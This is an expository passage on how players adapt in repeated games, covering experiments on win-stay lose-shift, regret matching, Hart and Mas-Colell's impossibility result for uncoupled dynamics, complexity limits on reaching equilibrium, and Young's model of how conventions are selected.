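The reverse holds on the path, where two walkers who both switch sides after every collision never get past each other, but if only one switches at a time, they pass after a single change. So whether the rule leads to a good outcome depends on the game and the timing.

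### What people did

In the 1956 experiment, pairs who received strong shocks gave each other points on about 65% of presses by the end, while pairs who received weak shocks did not improve. Siegel explains that a weak shock may not be unpleasant enough to make people switch. Most later experiments took points away instead of giving shocks. According to Colman and colleagues, the share of rewarding choices typically reached about 75% after 200 rounds, and a small number of pairs settled on rewarding each other every time. This is much slower than the three rounds in the table.

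Kelley and colleagues (1962) compared the two kinds of timing and found that pairs who knew nothing about each other did better with simultaneous moves, as the rule predicts. But only 11 of 30 pairs solved the problem in one comparable set-up and 12 of 22 in another. In a 1966 experiment with a stricter disguise, people thought they were predicting which light would come on, and there were 3 successes in 20.

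Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with computers and real money. Ten pairs made 200 choices each and got 5 pence or nothing after each one. None of the players guessed that another person was involved, and the share of rewarding choices rose slowly but significantly. Players repeated their choice more than twice as often as they changed it after a reward, but were about as likely to repeat as to change after getting nothing. Earlier researchers had found the same, so people seem to follow the first half of the rule but not the second.

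Siegel's results raise doubts even about that. She tested 19 pairs of children from the first three grades of school, and 10 pairs learned to reward each other without help. But the children followed the rule only about half the time, no more than chance, and this did not increase significantly. She concluded that people may not need the rule to end up cooperating. But that leaves the slow improvement without a good explanation, and Colman and colleagues think only some noisy form of the rule could plausibly explain it.

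Knowing about the other person did not reliably help. Sidowski found in 1957 that it made no difference, and the informed pairs in Colman and colleagues' second experiment did slightly worse than the uninformed pairs in the first. Kelley and colleagues got a clear improvement, but they had introduced the players to each other and drawn them a diagram of how the buttons worked. Knowing that their results are linked seems to help people only if they also know how.

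The rule also works badly in larger groups. Suppose three people sit in a ring and each person's choice determines the next person's result. If all follow the rule exactly, they reach mutual reward only if all three start by pressing the same kind of button, which happens one time in four. In theory the rule always works for rings of four, but Colman and colleagues found no learning in groups of three, four or six, probably because a single wrong move upsets the whole sequence.

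### Acting on regret

A player with a slightly better memory can ask what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, turned this question into a rule called *regret matching*.

Suppose ego and alter have met on the path ten times. Ego kept left on six of those days, including today, and on four of the six alter was on the right and they blocked each other. If ego had kept right on all six days, they would have passed four times instead of twice. Ego's regret for keeping left is this gain of 2 divided by the ten days, or 0.2. Tomorrow ego switches to the right with a probability proportional to the regret, say a quarter of it, or 5%, and otherwise keeps left. If keeping right would have done no better, ego doesn't switch.

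The rule avoids the problem of the two walkers who counted each other's past moves and always switched together. Suppose ego and alter block each other on the first day. Each has a regret of 1 and switches with probability 1/4. The chance that exactly one of them switches is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. If that happens, they pass on the second day, neither has any regret, and they keep to that side from then on. If both switch or neither does, they are blocked again and get another chance.

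Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone follows the rule, the shares of rounds in which the players choose each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which choices can depend on a shared signal. This holds with probability 1 in every finite game. Each player needs to know their own payoffs and everyone's past actions, but not the others' payoffs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently. Hart and Mas-Colell wrote that their rule could not guarantee one, for two reasons. The players all react to the same past, which therefore works as a shared signal. The set of Nash equilibria is also mathematically more complicated than the set of correlated equilibria, which can be described with simple linear inequalities. The theorem is also about averages, and the shares may drift within the set of correlated equilibria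 without settling on one point.

In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell extended the idea to players who see only their own payoffs. A player doesn't know how many others there are or what they do, yet play still approaches correlated equilibria. The students in the booths are in nearly the same position, but for them this guarantee rules nothing out. A student's own button never affects his own result, so every pattern of presses is a correlated equilibrium. Under the original regret rule, a student would never regret anything, and two students who began by shocking each other would continue forever, whereas under win–stay, lose–shift they would stop after one round.

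### Why uncoupled rules can miss an equilibrium

Fictitious play, win–stay lose–shift and regret matching are all *uncoupled*, meaning that a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural requirement, because people can often see what others do but not how much those others like the results.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule of this kind always works. They considered smooth, deterministic rules, in which each player's odds change continuously depending only on everyone's current odds and the player's own payoffs. For every such rule, there are games with exactly one equilibrium in which play does not converge to it, even though the players don't have to choose between several. This is true whether or not the players are rational, or even trying to do well.

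The trouble arises because a player's odds in a mixed equilibrium are the ones that make another player indifferent. They therefore depend on the other player's payoffs, which an uncoupled player doesn't use. In the chase to Dover, for example, Holmes's odds of 2 in 5 came from Moriarty's payoffs.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses a game with three players, A, B and C, who each show heads or tails. A wins 1 by showing a different side from B, B by differing from C, and C by differing from A. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. Suppose B and C still toss fair coins, but A shows heads 51% of the time.

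1. Imagine a second game in which C gets 51/49, or about 1.04, for winning with heads and still gets 1 for winning with tails. Nothing else is different. If A shows heads 51% of the time, C now does equally well with either side, so these odds are the equilibrium of the second game.
2. A rule that converges to equilibrium has to leave A alone in the second game.
3. A's own payoffs are the same in both games, and so are everyone's odds. An uncoupled rule therefore has to leave A alone in the first game too, where 51% is wrong.

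The same argument applies to B and C, so none of the three corrects their own small errors, and only the others' reactions could. C exploits A's extra heads by showing more tails, B reacts to C, A reacts to B, and the error travels round the ring. In a smooth system, the rates at which small errors grow or shrink add up to the total of the players' self-correction, which here is zero. If some errors shrink, others must grow, and play moves away from the equilibrium.

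Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in some kinds of game, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that players who know the kind of game already know something about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, ego can work out alter's payoffs from ego's own. The walkers are in a similar position, since each knows that the other wants to pass.

The theorem also bears on Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, that players are in equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and the others' choices and choose best responses. An uncoupled player uses the same information, but it isn't enough to guarantee that players who start out of equilibrium will reach one. Hart and Mas-Colell concluded that reaching an equilibrium requires more than being in one. They added, half seriously, that there must be "some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the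 dynamic". Regret matching can be uncoupled because correlated equilibrium already allows the players' choices to be linked.

### What chance and memory add

The theorem covers only rules without randomness or memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, the same researchers, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), asked what happens if players choose in separate rounds, sometimes at random, and remember a little. They started with games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

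Remembering only the last round isn't enough in general to reach equilibrium. A player who is already choosing a best response has to stay put because, as far as they can tell from their own payoffs, the players may already be at the game's only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell built a game in which, at every point outside the equilibrium, only one of the two players has a reason to move. If neither player is playing their equilibrium action, a move by one of them can't reach the equilibrium. If one player already is, the other's current action is also a best response, so the other stays put.

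Players can reach equilibrium by remembering only the last two rounds. If no one changed their action between those rounds and a player's own action is a best response to the others', the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Sooner or later the players repeat an equilibrium by chance, and from then on they all stay there. On the path, ego and alter choose sides at random until they have passed on the same side twice in a row, which takes ten meetings on average.

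With longer memories, similar rules bring average play close to a mixed equilibrium. But Hart and Mas-Colell describe all of these rules as forms of exhaustive search, and they think the experimenting is essential. If players only avoid whatever is currently their worst action, play again fails to converge in the game of A, B and C. The rules are therefore closer to trying options until one works than to how people plausibly improve their choices.

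Search also slows rapidly as the game grows. With ten players who have two actions each, there are 1,024 combinations, and if only one is an equilibrium, the players need about a million rounds to land on it twice in a row.

Simple rules work better in typical games than in the worst ones. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when there are many players with few actions each, a simple rule finds an equilibrium in which no player randomizes in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one.

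### Limits on speed

Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, asked whether a cleverer rule could be much faster. They counted how many bits players must exchange, through their moves or otherwise, to reach equilibrium if each starts out knowing only their own payoffs.

The argument divides the players into two halves. Each half has a private list of combinations of actions that its members like. If the current combination isn't on a half's list, two members of that half play matching pennies with each other, so one of them always wants to switch. A combination can therefore be an equilibrium without randomizing only if it is on both lists. To find out whether such an equilibrium exists, the halves have to learn whether their lists overlap, which in the worst case takes as many bits as there are possible combinations. With 30 players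 and two actions each, that is more than a billion bits. If each player reveals one bit per round, they need about 36 million rounds.

The number of bits also grows exponentially with the number of players for mixed equilibria. For correlated equilibria it grows only polynomially, which is far slower. Two walkers have only four combinations to consider, so this growth is not a problem for them.

Another limit applies even if everyone knows everyone's payoffs. From 2006 on, Daskalakis, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and other computer scientists showed that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard, even for two players with many actions. The problem is as hard as any in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but finding it by following the proof that it exists may take an enormous number of steps. Researchers doubt that a fast method exists for all such problems. A rule of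 adjustment that quickly led players to equilibrium in every game would provide one, because a computer could simulate the players.

### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

Players may not reach a Nash equilibrium even with unlimited time. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found a game in which no smooth, deterministic rule without memory can converge to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, in a strong sense of convergence. This holds even if the rule uses everybody's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell did not allow.

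Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the set of all possible odds for the players' moves does not, a rule that carried every starting point smoothly onto the loop would be like pulling a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. This is impossible, so some starting points must end up elsewhere.

The loop exists only because of exact ties between payoffs, and almost all games have none. Milionis and colleagues partly answered this by showing that in many nearby games, players can't reliably reach even approximate equilibria. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the ties matter for exact equilibria, because in a game without them the players could pick one equilibrium and always reach it by moving straight toward it.

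This rule is useless as an account of learning, since the players have to find the equilibrium before they take the first step. Biggar and colleagues suspect that any rule that always reaches equilibrium has a similar problem. They conjecture that if each step of such a rule is easy to compute, then every problem in PPAD has a fast solution. They proved that two families of rules are hard to compute, given standard assumptions, and that any easily computed rule with an equally easy measure of its progress would have surprising consequences for computer science. The full conjecture is still open. It is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps could need an astronomical number of them, so it wouldn't immediately give a fast method.

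### How mistakes can select a convention

Adjusting to results can also explain which of several equilibria a population ends up in. In a 1993 model by the economist Peyton Young, one person from each side of a game plays in each round. Each player looks at a random sample of what people on the other side did recently and usually chooses a best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

If samples are small enough compared with the record they come from, the walkers settle on a rule even if nobody ever makes a mistake. Ego and alter may both happen to hear mostly of people keeping left. They then keep left themselves, which makes later samples lean further to the left, until the record contains nothing else. Chance in sampling thus provides the first precedent that a convention needs in David Lewis's account.

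Mistakes mean that no convention is permanent. Suppose people look at 10 of the last 30 choices and make a mistake one time in a hundred. In a town where everyone keeps left, someone has a reason to try the right only if at least five of the ten choices in their sample were mistakes. This happens about once in 21 million meetings, which is once every 57,000 years with one meeting a day, or every 57 years with a thousand a day. If people looked at only 4 of the last 12 choices, two mistakes would be enough, and this would happen about once every 850 meetings. The wait therefore depends heavily on how much people remember, and it can be far longer than any town's history. Conventions can also change by order, as when the Swedish government moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967.

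Left and right are equally hard to leave, so in the model neither is more likely in the long run. In Aumann's stag hunt, by contrast, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter has more than a 7/8 chance of doing so, so in a sample of ten, at least nine must have hunted the stag.

| Current convention | Mistakes needed in one sample | How often to expect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone hunts the stag | 2 | About once in 120 meetings |
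| Everyone hunts hares | 9 | Less than once in 100 billion meetings |

Some mistaken switches to hunting hares have no lasting effect, but they happen so often that one soon establishes hare hunting as the convention. Going back is practically impossible. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, a population in a two-by-two coordination game spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave. In the stag hunt, that is the hare convention, which leaves everybody worse off. Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of losses also favours hares, since a hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium alone loses 7, while one who leaves the stag equilibrium alone loses only 1. Their full theory still selects the stag, because it gives priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone.

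Colman and colleagues quote Young's later claim that evolution can replace "high (and implausible) rationality when the adaptive process has enough time". There is plenty of time in the stag hunt for players to switch to hares, but there may be too little on the path for any change, in which case whichever rule came first will last.

The selection also depends on who makes which mistakes. Suppose that hunters who live on hares are bold and try the stag three times in ten, while stag hunters go after hares by mistake only once in a thousand. A sample that justifies switching from hares to the stag would then occur about three times as often as one that justifies the opposite switch. Young's players deviate at random, but a theorist has to know why people deviate to predict which convention they will reach.
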